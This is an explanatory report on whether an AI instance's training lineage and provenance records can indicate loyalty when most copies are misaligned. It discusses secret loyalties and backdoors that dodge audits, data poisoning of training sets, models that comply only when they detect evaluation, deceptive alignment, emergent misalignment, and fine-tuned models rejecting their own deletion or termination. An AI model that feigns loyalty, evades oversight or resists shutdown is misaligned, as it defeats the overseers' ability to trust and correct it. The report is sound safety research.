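# Lineage and provenance as evidence of which AI instances could be loyal

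## What lineage, provenance and loyalty mean for an AI instance

An AI instance is one running copy of an AI model. Its lineage is the history that produced that copy: the saved versions of the model from which it descends, the training each version received, and the instructions and messages the copy has taken in since it started. A provenance record is a document or log of this history. Developers keep such records for everyday purposes, such as reproducing a result or tracing a fault to the training run that introduced it. In AI safety, lineage might also help people judge which instances they could still trust if many others had turned against them.

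Suppose that an organisation runs thousands of instances of an AI system, some exact copies of one another and some variants. Most have become misaligned, meaning that they pursue ends the people responsible for them would reject, and they hide it. A few may still side with humans. The organisation wants to find those few, perhaps because it needs capable help in investigating the rest. A capable impostor will pass the obvious behavioural tests, such as a question about its values, a chance to cheat or an order to shut down. It can work out what a loyal instance would do, and it loses little by doing the same until it has a chance to take something valuable. If nearly all loyal instances and nearly all disloyal ones pass a test, a pass hardly changes the odds. Origin is a different kind of evidence, because an instance cannot change what it was trained on by behaving well now.

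### How one model becomes many instances

Most of these systems are large language models, networks that read text and continue it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds, begin as random values. In pretraining, the developer's software runs the network over an enormous body of text, compares each predicted token with the one that follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The resulting model can continue almost any document in almost any voice, including a villain's. At intervals, the software saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Two instances that start from different checkpoints of the same run share all training up to the earlier checkpoint, but only the instance from the later checkpoint has the training that came between them.

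Next comes post-training, in which the developer trains the model on examples of the conduct it wants, and then on the model's own scored attempts, so that high-scoring kinds of output become more probable. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes a view, found in recent research, that post-training and the operator's standing instructions together shape the persona of a helpful assistant, and that the model by default produces what that persona would say. If a model acquires loyalty at all, post-training is the obvious stage for it to do so. Post-training can also go wrong, since a flawed scoring process can reward conduct that nobody intended.

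Developers often fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller body of data for a particular job or customer. Each such line of training is a branch, which splits off from a shared checkpoint and continues with its own data or rewards. An experiment in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) suggests that a little training can set branches apart. Hao and Ho made five branches from each of five openly available models. They trained each branch on 1,200 short dialogues teaching it that "I" refers to one of five things: its weights, its running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues contained no wishes, plans or value judgments. Yet the branches trained to identify with their weights rejected a proposal to replace and delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did, and those trained to identify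 with their running process rejected its termination 52 points more often. The models chose among labelled options in a written scenario, so the results show a shift in stated decisions but don't establish what the same models would do with real control over a server.

In deployment, the operator copies the finished weights onto many machines, and each conversation or task adds its own context of instructions, stored memory, tool output, and messages from people or other instances. In this report, an instance means the weights together with that current context, not the machine running them. Beckmann and Butlin point out that successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, while a single processor handles several conversations at once. Impounding one server would therefore not isolate one instance.

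Instances with identical weights can still differ because of their context. As the network processes each token, it stores two sets of numbers. One indexes the kind of information present at that token, and the other encodes the information itself. The network uses both sets when it processes later tokens. Two copies that have read different messages therefore have different internal states when they receive the same request, and they may answer it differently.

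### Descent and the record of it

An instance's lineage is its actual history, whether or not anyone recorded it. Suppose a company's register lists an instance as running the March checkpoint, but in April somebody swapped the weights file without telling the register's keeper. The swap is part of the instance's lineage but is missing from its provenance record, so the record is false even though nobody forged it. A record can also be accurate but incomplete, for example if it names the right checkpoint but omits the memory file that the instance loaded an hour ago.

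An instance can also have more than one line of ancestors, because developers train models on text that other models wrote, and some merge the weights of several models into one. A record that lists only the checkpoint leaves out the other lines.

Some records use hashes or digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing the file almost certainly changes the hash. A digital signature ties a statement to the holder of a secret key. Both make some alterations easy to notice, but neither guarantees that the original statement was true.

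An instance's own account of its origins is weak evidence, because it depends on what its training data and context contain about them. Its style is little better as evidence. In *This Is So Claude!*, Loi (2026) suggests that when users find a reply typical of Claude, Anthropic's model, they may be recognising a real and stable pattern of dispositions. He presents this as an untested hypothesis. Even if he is right, the pattern does not identify the source, because a human parodist or another model can sound like Claude, and Claude can follow an instruction to sound like something else.

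### What counts as loyalty

The philosophical literature on loyalty deals mostly with people. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Loyalty*, Kleinig (2026) defines loyalty as a practical disposition to persist in an attachment that one values for its own sake, even when doing so may be to one's disadvantage. The loyal person acts to secure the interests of the object of that attachment, or at least not to endanger them. Kleinig puts more weight on conduct than on strength of feeling, especially on staying with the other party when leaving would be advantageous. He also discusses George Fletcher's proposal that a loyal person would refuse to follow a competitor if one appeared and beckoned. Kleinig objects that many loyal acts, such as fetching a friend at two in the morning, involve no competitor.

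For this report, an AI instance is loyal if it is disposed to act for the humans it legitimately serves, even when disloyalty would go unseen. This definition doesn't require valued attachment or any inner feeling. It does include what the instance would do unobserved, which makes loyalty hard to test, since somebody was watching in every observed case. Whom an instance legitimately serves depends on laws, contracts and company rules, and can't be determined by inspecting its weights.

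Loyalty is different from obedience. An instance that obeys whoever holds the password will obey a thief who has stolen it, whereas a loyal one might refuse. Kleinig's entry describes how subjects dismayed by a corrupt king had to explain that they were still loyal to the institution of kingship. Similarly, if one manager ordered a loyal instance to deceive the rest of the company, an observer who saw only its refusal might mistake that for rebellion.

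An instance with a clean history is not necessarily loyal. Here, "the corruption" means whatever event made some instances disloyal, whether an accident of training, deliberate tampering, or later influence through context. An instance that the corruption never reached may not have been loyal in the first place. For example, a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining has not yet been trained to serve anybody. Corrupted instances may also still be loyal, if the tampering was clumsy or the training too brief.

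Secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to advance the interests of one particular actor. Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained narrow versions of it into research models. Their paper, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, distinguishes it from a simpler backdoor, in which a fixed trigger sets off a fixed response. With a secret loyalty, the attacker doesn't have to choose the response in advance, and the circumstances that trigger it can also vary. Such an instance might easily pass Fletcher's test, but its loyalty would be to the wrong party. It counts as disloyal here even when its hidden beneficiary is someone it legitimately serves, such as a senior executive, because it conceals what it does for that person from everyone else with a claim on it. Many misaligned instances would have no such beneficiary. An accident of training can leave an instance disloyal to its operators without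 making it loyal to anyone.

### Weights, character or context

In a forum discussion of secret loyalties, a commenter asked for an operational definition of loyalty, and whether it comes from post-training adjustments or from the prompt that an application gives the model. The commenter also objected that loyalty is hard to map onto language models because they lack the continuity that humans have.

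Philosophers have debated the related question of which entity, if any, holds the attitudes that a language model seems to express. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers rejects the abstract model and the hardware, and settles on virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. Jonathan Birch, whose argument Beckmann and Butlin discuss, doubts that anything persists even through a conversation. He thinks only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step to the next, which is far too little to make a lasting subject. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the stored internal states carry much more information than the transcript. In Llama 3 70B, which they call small by current standards, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions, each carrying a signal of 128 numbers.

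The reply is a good one, but only within a single conversation. A new conversation with the same model inherits the weights and perhaps a memory file, but none of those links. So the forum objection has force against loyalty in the full human sense, the kind friends build over decades, but much less against loyalty as a disposition. A glass that exists for an hour is fragile during that hour, and a short-lived instance can likewise be disposed to hand over a secret key, or not to, if nobody were looking.

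The disposition is best understood as belonging to the instance, meaning the weights and context together. The same weights can respond loyally in one context and treacherously in another, so calling a set of weights loyal can only be shorthand for a claim about the instances that run on them, across the contexts they are likely to meet. A trained character is closer to what people mean by loyalty, but Loi notes that the same character may occur in different bearers, and that one bearer may persist while its character changes. A message that persuades one instance to serve a new master also leaves other instances of the same weights unchanged, unless it reaches them too. If an operator swaps in a different model halfway through a conversation, the user may feel that the same partner is still talking, but the new weights bring a new lineage, so loyalty has to be assessed again.

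Training can also change what an instance counts as itself. When Hao and Ho told the original models that an identical copy was running elsewhere, the models judged the copy to be themselves in fewer than 1% of responses. After training, the figure was 70% for the branches that identified with their weights and 83% for those that identified with their preferences. If most copies in a population are disloyal, an instance that regards them as itself might be readier to take their side, though Hao and Ho did not test this. Their result does show that what an instance regards as its kin can change while its ancestry up to the branching point stays the same.

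### History as evidence and history as ingredient

An attitude's history can be evidence that the attitude exists, as a doctor's training is evidence of skill. It can also be part of what makes the attitude genuine, so that the same state of mind with a different past would not count. Philosophers have discussed this second role mostly in connection with moral responsibility. Cyr, in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*, adapts a case from Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who loves working twelve hours a day, and Beth is a colleague with other values until brainwashers, hired by their dean, install Ann's values in her. Beth then stays late to review a manuscript. Historicists hold that the way Beth acquired her values can undermine her responsibility for staying late, while structuralists hold that only her psychological make-up at the time counts. Cyr holds that Beth is responsible,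 but less so than Ann would be. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* defends the view that the process by which someone acquires values is largely irrelevant to responsibility. These views don't settle whether an implanted loyalty is real, though a historicist about responsibility might be tempted to say that it is not.

An operator who wants to know whether an instance will betray them does not need to settle that dispute. Two instances with identical weights, contexts and settings have the same probability of every response, even if a careful developer produced one and a thief produced the other. An instance's past affects its conduct only through its present weights, context and settings. In the search for loyal instances, lineage may be useful as evidence only because people cannot reliably read loyalty directly from the weights and context.

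Lineage can show that an instance could be loyal without showing that it probably is. For example, somebody might poison the training data of a branch that runs 900 of 1,000 instances. If the other 100 split off before the poisoning and have had no contact with the rest, they could be loyal, in the sense that no known cause rules it out. But their shared ancestor may never have acquired any loyalty in post-training, or a second, undiscovered corruption may have reached all 1,000. Which instances could be loyal also depends on what investigators know. If they discovered that second corruption, they would rule out the 100 as well, even though no instance had changed. To conclude that the 100 are probably loyal, investigators would need some estimate of how often instances with that kind of history turn out to be loyal, and the absence of a known cause of disloyalty does not provide one.

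## How an instance's history can set a prior probability of loyalty

An estimate of how often instances with a given history turn out to be loyal can serve as a prior probability, meaning the probability that investigators give to loyalty before they take an instance's conduct into account. Bayes' rule then fixes how far a piece of conduct should move that figure. In odds form, with E standing for the evidence, it is one multiplication:

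P(loyal given E) / P(disloyal given E) = [P(loyal) / P(disloyal)] × [P(E given loyal) / P(E given disloyal)]

The left side is the odds that the instance is loyal, given the evidence. A probability of 0.1 is odds of 1 to 9. The right side multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the instance is loyal than if it is disloyal. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), evidence is relevant only if it can discriminate between the truth and the falsity of the hypothesis.

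### Why a passed test barely moves the odds

Suppose that loyal instances pass an honesty test 99% of the time, failing only when they misread it, and that disloyal instances feigning loyalty pass it 97% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.99 divided by 0.97, or about 1.02, so a pass raises a prior probability of loyalty from 0.1 to about 0.102. A failure is stronger evidence because disloyal instances fail three times as often as loyal ones. It lowers the probability from 0.1 to about 0.036. Twenty passes in a row would raise the probability from 0.1 to only about 0.14, even if a feigning instance's failures were independent, and a feigning instance that has worked out what the test looks like will probably not fail at all.

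In the limiting case, two hypotheses about a model assign the same probability to every result the evaluator could collect, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls such hypotheses behaviourally equivalent under that set of tests. He argues that when a model can detect some signal correlated with being tested, a finite set of tests can't single out the aligned hypothesis. Compliance shows only that the model has one of the policies that comply under those tests, and these policies may diverge everywhere else. The theorem depends on assumptions about which policies a model can express and what the evaluator can see. To show that a model can comply under test and diverge elsewhere, he fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. It then complied perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and diverged when the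 wording only implied one.

That demonstration also suggests that disguising the test better could push the ratio away from 1. Santos-Grueiro accepts that behavioural tests can expose violations and put bounds on conduct within the range they cover, but he thinks telling the remaining candidates apart takes information beyond a model's inputs and outputs.

Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned Qwen models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to urge users towards extreme harmful acts in favour of one politician, but only under narrow conditions. Otherwise the models acted as ordinary helpful assistants, so most tests would miss the conditions and get much the same answers from them as from a clean model.

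### Causes and symptoms

Lineage could supply the further information that Santos-Grueiro wants. Training precedes an instance's disposition and helps produce it, whereas a disloyal instance can adjust its later conduct. Similarly, a port doctor who suspects that passengers take aspirin to hide a fever can't rely on a thermometer, but she can still find out which ship they came on.

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, draws the same distinction for evidence in court. In her example, a taxi weaving wildly at night forces Mrs Smith into a parked car. A witness who thought the taxi looked red would supply what Thomson calls backward-looking evidence against the Red Cab Company, because the taxi's colour would explain what the witness saw. If Red Cab had given its drivers a party that evening that turned into a drunken brawl, the party would be forward-looking evidence,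 because it would explain the accident. Similarly, a passed test is backward-looking evidence about an instance's disposition, because the disposition would explain the pass, while a poisoned fine-tuning run is forward-looking evidence, because it would explain the disposition.

Some actors could tamper with an instance's history, even though that history predates the instance. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on hidden tampering with AI systems, lists misaligned AI agents among the actors who might corrupt a model. An earlier disloyal model that helped prepare training data could therefore shape the lineage of its successors. A disloyal instance might also falsify the record of its own descent, and investigators have to allow for that.

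### The argument from history

To get from a history to a belief in loyalty, investigators need four premises:

1. The disloyalty in the population has a cause that acted at some place in the lineage.
2. This instance escaped that cause.
3. No other cause sufficient for disloyalty reached it.
4. An uncorrupted instance of its kind would be loyal.

An instance is loyal if the corruption had a cause with a location, the instance escaped that cause, nothing else corrupted it, and an uncorrupted instance is loyal. In practice, these conditions are uncertain. Investigators who accept the first can multiply the probabilities of the other three, each conditional on the ones before it. Even if each is fairly likely, at 0.8, the probability of loyalty is only about 0.51.

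Disloyalty most plausibly has a definite place of entry when somebody planted it. Banerjee and Aarne judge that an attacker's main routes are poisoning the pretraining data or the post-training data. In a scenario they set in 2028, Chinese intelligence operatives break into an AI company's systems, learn what its data filters let through, and flood public code repositories with text that will pass. The disloyalty in this scenario has a definite place of entry, though it could be very hard to find. Banerjee and Aarne cite a finding by Anthropic researchers that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

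If a model became disloyal by accident during training, there may be no single checkpoint that separates clean versions from corrupted ones. Thousands of slightly flawed rewards, spread over the whole of post-training, could each have nudged the model towards deceit. Or the disposition may have been there from early on and shown itself only when the model became capable enough to notice an opportunity. Investigators could then date the first bad act correctly and still have no clean earlier version to go back to.

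We can be most confident that an instance escaped corruption if it was saved before the corruption happened and hasn't changed since, because a file saved on Monday can't contain the effects of training on Tuesday. We can be less confident about a branch that split off before the corruption and was then trained separately. It may have been corrupted another way, for example if its fine-tuning data included text that a corrupted relative wrote.

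An instance can also be disloyal without ever having encountered its trigger. Banerjee and Aarne describe backdoors that lie dormant until two conditions hold at once, such as American-looking code and the name of a particular company. A copy that never met both conditions would never misbehave, but it would have the same weights as the copies that do. It counts as disloyal because it is still disposed to betray its users when the conditions arise.

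Finding one corruption is some evidence of others, since the weak access controls that let in one attacker would let in another. Banerjee and Aarne also name nation-states, insiders and terrorist organisations as possible attackers, and these could act without knowing of one another. They report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, placed malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, which let users bypass the model's safeguards. Similarly, a branch that split from the main line before a known corruption may have drawn on a public source that someone else had already poisoned. Two influences that are harmless separately might also corrupt an instance together, so checking each one on its own can miss their combined effect.

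The premise about uncorrupted instances requires an estimate of how often they are loyal, and that estimate still has to come from observing behaviour. Suppose a developer claims that 80% of its past branches were loyal. If it judged them by tests that a disloyal instance could pass by feigning loyalty, the 80% may only be the share that passed.

Of the four premises, this one has the least evidence. Researchers could get better evidence by planting disloyalty in models, as Lamerton and Roger did. They would then know which models are disloyal and could measure how often a given training history leaves a model loyal. That rate would apply to the models and methods they tried, and extending it to a far more capable system would be a guess.

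### An illustrative calculation

The figures in this example are illustrative. An organisation learns that a corruption has made most of its instances disloyal but does not know where it entered. Its investigators assign a probability of 0.3 to pretraining, 0.4 to the post-training that all its models share, 0.2 to the last fine-tuning of the deployed model, and 0.1 to messages that instances received after deployment.

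Three instances could be loyal. The first runs on a checkpoint saved just before post-training. It escaped unless the corruption entered in pretraining, so its chance of escape is 0.7, the sum of the chances that the corruption came in the shared post-training (0.4), the last fine-tuning (0.2) or the messages (0.1). The second runs on a sibling branch, which shares the post-training but split off before the last fine-tuning. It escaped if the corruption came in that fine-tuning or in the messages, a chance of 0.3. The third is a copy of the final model that has run in isolation since its release. It escaped only if the corruption came in the messages, a chance of 0.1.

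| Candidate | Chance that it escaped | Chance that it is loyal if uncorrupted | Prior probability of loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint from before post-training | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Sibling branch | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Isolated copy of the final model | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |

The checkpoint has the lower figure in the middle column because it has missed the training that would teach it to serve anyone. Its prior is still higher than the sibling's. But the 0.5 is a guess, and somebody who thinks that pretraining alone seldom produces loyalty might put it at 0.2. The checkpoint's prior would then drop to 0.14, below the sibling's 0.24. The two priors are equal when the guess is about 0.34. Going further back in the lineage improves the chance of escape but reduces the amount of training in loyalty, and investigators can't tell which effect is larger until they estimate how likely pretraining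 alone is to produce loyalty.

Evidence about the place of entry can raise the prior of every candidate. If an audit convinced the investigators that the pretraining data were clean, they would spread the 0.3 over the other routes in proportion to their probabilities. The checkpoint would then certainly have escaped, and restoring the original 0.5 would give priors of 0.5, 0.34 and 0.11. By comparison, passing the honesty test would raise the checkpoint's probability from 0.35 to about 0.355.

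The calculation assumes that exactly one corruption occurred, that it came by one of the four routes, and that the records of descent are accurate. It also assumes that an uncorrupted instance's chance of being loyal does not depend on where the corruption entered. Neither the checkpoint nor the sibling received the harmful messages. If both had, their priors would fall to 0.30 and 0.16, respectively.

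The table also assumes that no corrupted instance is loyal. If one corrupted instance in ten stayed loyal because the tampering was clumsy, the priors would rise to 0.38, 0.31 and 0.17. The isolated copy would gain the most because it is the most likely to be corrupted. More than one candidate could be loyal, so the three priors need not sum to 1. How strongly loyalty is correlated among related instances is a separate question.

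### Which group an instance belongs to

The figures of 0.5 and 0.8 are rates for kinds of instance, and any instance belongs to many kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with J. Doe, a randomly chosen American who was alive on 1 January 2000. About 2.4 million of 275 million Americans died that year, so Doe's probability of dying was just under 0.9%. Among the 16.6 million aged 75 or more, 1.36 million died, so if Doe was one of them the probability was 8.2%. Doe may also have been a non-smoker, a farmer and a twin, and each of those groups has its own death rate.

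Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It is most obvious for accounts that define probability as frequency within a group. Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that accounts based on logic, physical tendencies or degrees of belief also face versions of it, at least when they are substantive enough to guide anyone's judgement.

Suppose that 80% of the AI branches fine-tuned by one team were loyal, but only 30% of the branches with data from a certain supplier were. An instance from that team with data from that supplier belongs to both groups. Investigators may find only four branches that fit both descriptions. If they also require a match on the rest of the instance's lineage and its context, the group shrinks to the instance itself, and there is no rate left to use.

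Hájek answers part of the problem by arguing that every probability is conditional on something. The 80% given the team and the 30% given the supplier then don't conflict, because they have different conditions. He concedes that people still have to decide which condition to reason from. Hans Reichenbach's older advice was to use the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist. That is sensible, but it leaves a trade-off between how closely the group matches the instance and how many cases it contains.

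Investigators of lineage know a little about how dispositions arise, which helps them choose between groupings. Fine-tuning data can shape a disposition but a server's name can't, so if loyalty rates differed between servers, investigators would look for another cause. This rules out many groupings but doesn't narrow them to one. When two defensible groupings remain, investigators should carry both figures through the calculation. If one grouping gives 0.2 for the uncorrupted checkpoint and another gives 0.5, the prior lies between 0.14 and 0.35, and they can't yet rank it against the sibling's.

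### Evidence about a group and a verdict on one member

Even a rate that everyone accepts may seem the wrong kind of evidence for judging an individual. In the original version of Thomson's taxi case, Mrs Smith could not see the colour of the cab, and her only evidence against Red Cab is that it operated six of every ten cabs in town that night. The probability that the cab was Red Cab's is therefore 0.6. A civil court normally requires only a probability above 0.5, yet most people are reluctant to hold the company liable.

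Thomson adds a murder case in which Tice and Simonson, acting independently, fire at the same man, Tice with 95 pellets and Simonson with five. One pellet kills him, and nobody can tell who fired it. There is a 95% probability that Tice did, but it still seems wrong to convict him of the killing. Thomson suspects that people want evidence with a suitable causal connection to the fact in dispute, because without one a court could reach the right answer only by luck.

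Lineage meets part of this demand. Thomson compares two people who each expect someone else to lose a lottery. Alfred knows only that Bert holds five of the hundred tickets. Alice knows that the seller tore up Bertha's stub before the draw, which guarantees that Bertha will lose. In the same way, the date of an unaltered file that predates a corruption guarantees that the file escaped it. The claim that 80% of uncorrupted branches are loyal is closer to Alfred's evidence, unless the investigators also understand how the training produces loyalty. A prior based on history draws on both kinds of evidence.

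In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), Enoch, Spectre and Fisher explain the reluctance differently. They call a belief sensitive if the person probably wouldn't have held it if it were false. A finding that a Blue Bus Company bus caused some harm can be sensitive if it rests on an eyewitness who is right 70% of the time, but not if it rests on the company's 70% share of the local buses, because that share would be the same whichever company's bus caused the harm.

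By this test, investigators' belief that the older checkpoint escaped the corruption is sensitive, because if it had been saved afterward, a true record would show the later date and they would not believe it escaped. Any belief in its loyalty based on the same record is not sensitive, because if the checkpoint were disloyal for some undiscovered reason, the record would look the same and investigators would still give it the same probability of loyalty.

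Enoch and colleagues deny that the law should give up accuracy to gain sensitivity. They argue that parents should want their children to live under the courts that convict fewer innocent people, even if other courts' verdicts come closer to being knowledge. They think courts have a practical reason to distrust statistical evidence. If 98% of a stadium crowd got in without paying, and courts convict on that figure alone, a man at the gate has no reason to buy a ticket, because the court will convict him anyway.

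Trust by lineage alone would have a similar defect, because an instance's conduct could not change its standing, whether it came from a favoured branch or a suspect one. This matters only if instances respond to incentives. It gives investigators a reason to keep watching conduct as well, but it does not make lineage less informative.

Legal scholars and philosophers still disagree about purely statistical evidence. In *The Trouble with Statistical Evidence*, Schmalbeck finds Thomson's main argument unconvincing, though he is far from sure that she is wrong. Michael Pardo has argued that the law should look for safety, roughly that a finding could not easily have been mistaken, rather than sensitivity. Enoch and Spectre defend their account against him in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019). *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* (2025) describes how courts reject purely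 statistical evidence as a basis for liability in several settings, while such evidence is thought to be enough in suits over toxic exposure.

Whether investigators can rely on this prior probability depends on the decision they use it for. Enoch and colleagues accept that some decisions about resources and precautions can rest on statistics without seeming even initially suspect, and they think it is rational to avoid sandwiches from a deli with a questionable record. Choosing which candidate to examine first or which instances to disconnect is this kind of decision.

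Vouching for an instance to someone who will rely on it requires stronger evidence than deciding to investigate it. Thomson argues that a person who says "I know" invites others to depend on the claim, and that the more they would lose if it were false, the surer the speaker must be of having a guarantee. A 0.35 prior probability that the old checkpoint is loyal is ample reason to spend a week examining it, but it would be reckless to put that checkpoint in charge of investigating the others on that basis.

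## Whether instances with a common origin are loyal or disloyal together

The table of priors treats each candidate separately, but related instances may well be loyal or disloyal together. If a thousand instances run the same weights in similar contexts, and those weights dispose them to betray their operators, all thousand are disloyal. Lineage can single out loyal instances only if loyalty differs between lineages.

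### The case for a shared fate

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that the advanced AI systems in use at any one time will probably all be about equally aligned or all about equally misaligned. Much of his argument is economic. Training an advanced system costs far more than running it, so a developer that has trained one can afford to run many copies, and will fine-tune them for new jobs instead of training a new system for each. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to buy or license a copy than to build a rival. A government that won't depend on a foreign system may build its own, but it will probably imitate the approach that already worked, because a failed training run is so expensive. Less cautious developers will start building advanced systems once costs fall, but by then their systems will be well behind the best ones.

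When a commenter asked why misaligned systems would also share goals, Hubinger gave four reasons. Exact copies have the same goals, except perhaps for goals that refer to the copy itself, such as staying switched on. Fine-tuning mostly preserves an existing misaligned goal. A developer who repeats the same basic training process will usually get similar flawed goals, because training favours goals that are simple or fast to compute. Finally, a deceptive system that helps to build its successor can steer the successor towards its own goals.

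Hubinger concluded that aligned and misaligned AIs would not exist at the same time, so humans with aligned AI on their side should never have to bargain with a misaligned one. If so, searching for a loyal minority is hopeless. But his argument mainly concerns misalignment that arises from a training process that developers share. An attacker who poisons only one branch creates the mixture of aligned and misaligned AIs that Hubinger thought unlikely.

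### Does fine-tuning make a different model?

Commenters mostly disputed the claims about fine-tuning and repeated training. One accepted that developers would use similar algorithms, but expected them to fine-tune on very different data for different tasks, and thought alignment depends heavily on that data. Hubinger replied that once a system is general enough to do all the tasks, fine-tuning only shows it which task to do, and he didn't expect that to change whether the system is really trying to do the task. Another commenter suspected that fine-tuning can produce more or less a different model, and predicted that people would repeat training from scratch, regardless of cost, once they had seen it work.

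A further comment suggested that developers might learn to align models trained on examples but not agents trained by trial and error. A line of chatbots could then be loyal while a line of money-making agents was not. Lineage looks most useful as evidence in this case, because loyalty would depend on the training method, which the records should show.

Others looked to the history of technology, and one pointed out that the Messerschmitt 109, the Spitfire and the Zero, rival fighter planes of the Second World War, were much alike. The reply was that whether AI looks uniform or varied depends on whether one compares it with fighter planes or with vehicles in general, which is the reference class problem again.

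In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on narrow bad material, such as insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated prompts. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that further fine-tuning on only 200 harmless examples fully suppressed misalignment caused by training on insecure code. That counts against the view that fine-tuning preserves a model's existing goals. However, ordinary questions were enough to reveal the misalignment in these models. A model that was hiding its goal would already give harmless answers to harmless prompts, so the same 200 examples might not change the goal.

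A later forum post, written under Hubinger's mentorship, looked for technical support for his view. It starts from a standard way of splitting up a model's expected squared error:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

Variance is how widely the predictions of separately trained models scatter around their average. In several studies, variance rose with model size, peaked and then fell. If this holds generally, very large models trained separately should behave more alike than medium-sized ones. The post adds that neural networks seem to favour simple functions even before training, which would also push separate runs towards similar solutions.

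The post's author was only somewhat persuaded. The studies consider the idealised case of unlimited data, and some variance remains, on the order of 0.001 in one of them. Nobody knows how much variance would make two systems differ in alignment. The average variance over ordinary inputs could also be tiny even if two models behaved quite differently in the few situations where betrayal would benefit them.

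### Path dependence

Whether models from separate training runs are loyal or disloyal together depends on path dependence, a term Hubinger uses in his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. If path dependence is high, similar training runs can produce very different models, because small early differences affect what the model learns next. If it is low, similar runs reach essentially the same simple solution regardless of what happened early on.

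Hubinger gave evidence for both high and low path dependence. Researchers fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, several times on the same data, and the resulting versions sometimes handled new material alike and sometimes completely differently, which suggests high path dependence. His evidence for low path dependence was "grokking", in which a network learning an arithmetic task performs poorly for a long time and then settles on the exact algorithm. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence, but thought that both were plausible and that the truth might lie between them.

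His subject is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can survive training and pursue some other goal. In his account of how this could happen under high path dependence, a model starts with proxies, rough stand-ins for what its developers want. For example, an agent in a video game may learn to run to the right because the coin has always been there. If training perfects the proxies before the model understands that it is being trained, the model has nothing to gain from deception. If the model understands this first, training could replace the proxies with a pointer to the model's own picture of what its developers want. Or training could turn the proxies into long-term goals, and the model would work out that the best way to achieve them is to behave well for now. Making the proxies long-term is a small change that immediately raises the model's score.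 Afterwards, training would put almost no pressure on the model's goals, because it would behave equally well whatever they were.

On this account, if path dependence is high, one model could by chance perfect its proxies early and become loyal while its sibling became deceptive. But Hubinger thinks the early route to loyalty is very unlikely and the deceptive route is short and easy, so loyal siblings would be possible but uncommon. Two deceptive siblings might also have different goals, since each would keep whatever proxies it had when it became deceptive.

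Under low path dependence, he asks which kind of model is simplest to specify and quickest to run. A deceptive model is simpler because almost any long-term goal will do, whereas a loyal model has to encode what its developers want or how to find it out. But the deceptive model is also slower, because it has to take extra steps to work out that it should play along. Whichever consideration matters more would decide the outcome in every run of the same kind, so investigators could expect a difference in loyalty only between lines that had different kinds of training, or where one line had been tampered with and another had not.

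Branches from one checkpoint have less room to differ than separate runs do, even if path dependence is high, because they share all their training up to the split. If a disloyal motive formed before the split, every branch inherited it, and only later training could have removed it.

### What repeated training shows

The simplest test of path dependence is to train the same model several times and change only the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training text. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) did this for small language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. Within each size, nearly all the runs reached similar accuracy and went through the same phases of learning at about the same time.

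However, runs with similar scores often gave different answers. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, settled at about 0.5, where 1 means that two models always agree and 0 means that they agree no more often than chance would produce. If chance alone would make two models agree on 25% of questions, a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on 62.5%. Two of the fifty runs, both at the largest size, also had sudden, severe drops in performance. Statistics computed from their weights diverged from those of the other runs long before their test scores fell.

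So a seed can change particular answers considerably, and occasionally the whole course of a run. But these models were tiny and had no post-training to make them serve anyone. They disagreed over multiple-choice questions, many of which were hard for them. The experiment shows that siblings with the same score can give different answers, but not how often they differ in motive.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, came closer to studying motives, though they varied the learning schedule, which sets how large the weight adjustments are over the course of training, instead of the seed. They repeatedly fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, on risky financial advice, and looked for a run that had learned the bad advice at least as well as another but misbehaved less elsewhere. They found no meaningful example of one, and the apparent gaps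 between runs shrank as they tested on more questions. This suggests low path dependence, at least over a short stretch of training on one dataset. However, all the runs started from the same finished model, so they shared most of their training history.

The training data made a clearer difference. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports on fine-tuning GPT-4o on correct and incorrect advice in several domains, with three seeds for each dataset. Incorrect advice produced broad misalignment, but correct advice did not. Different kinds of bad advice can have similar effects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three fine-tuned versions of one model, which gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time after training on bad medical advice, 34.5% after bad financial advice and 27.3% after bad sports advice, over 1,344 answers each.

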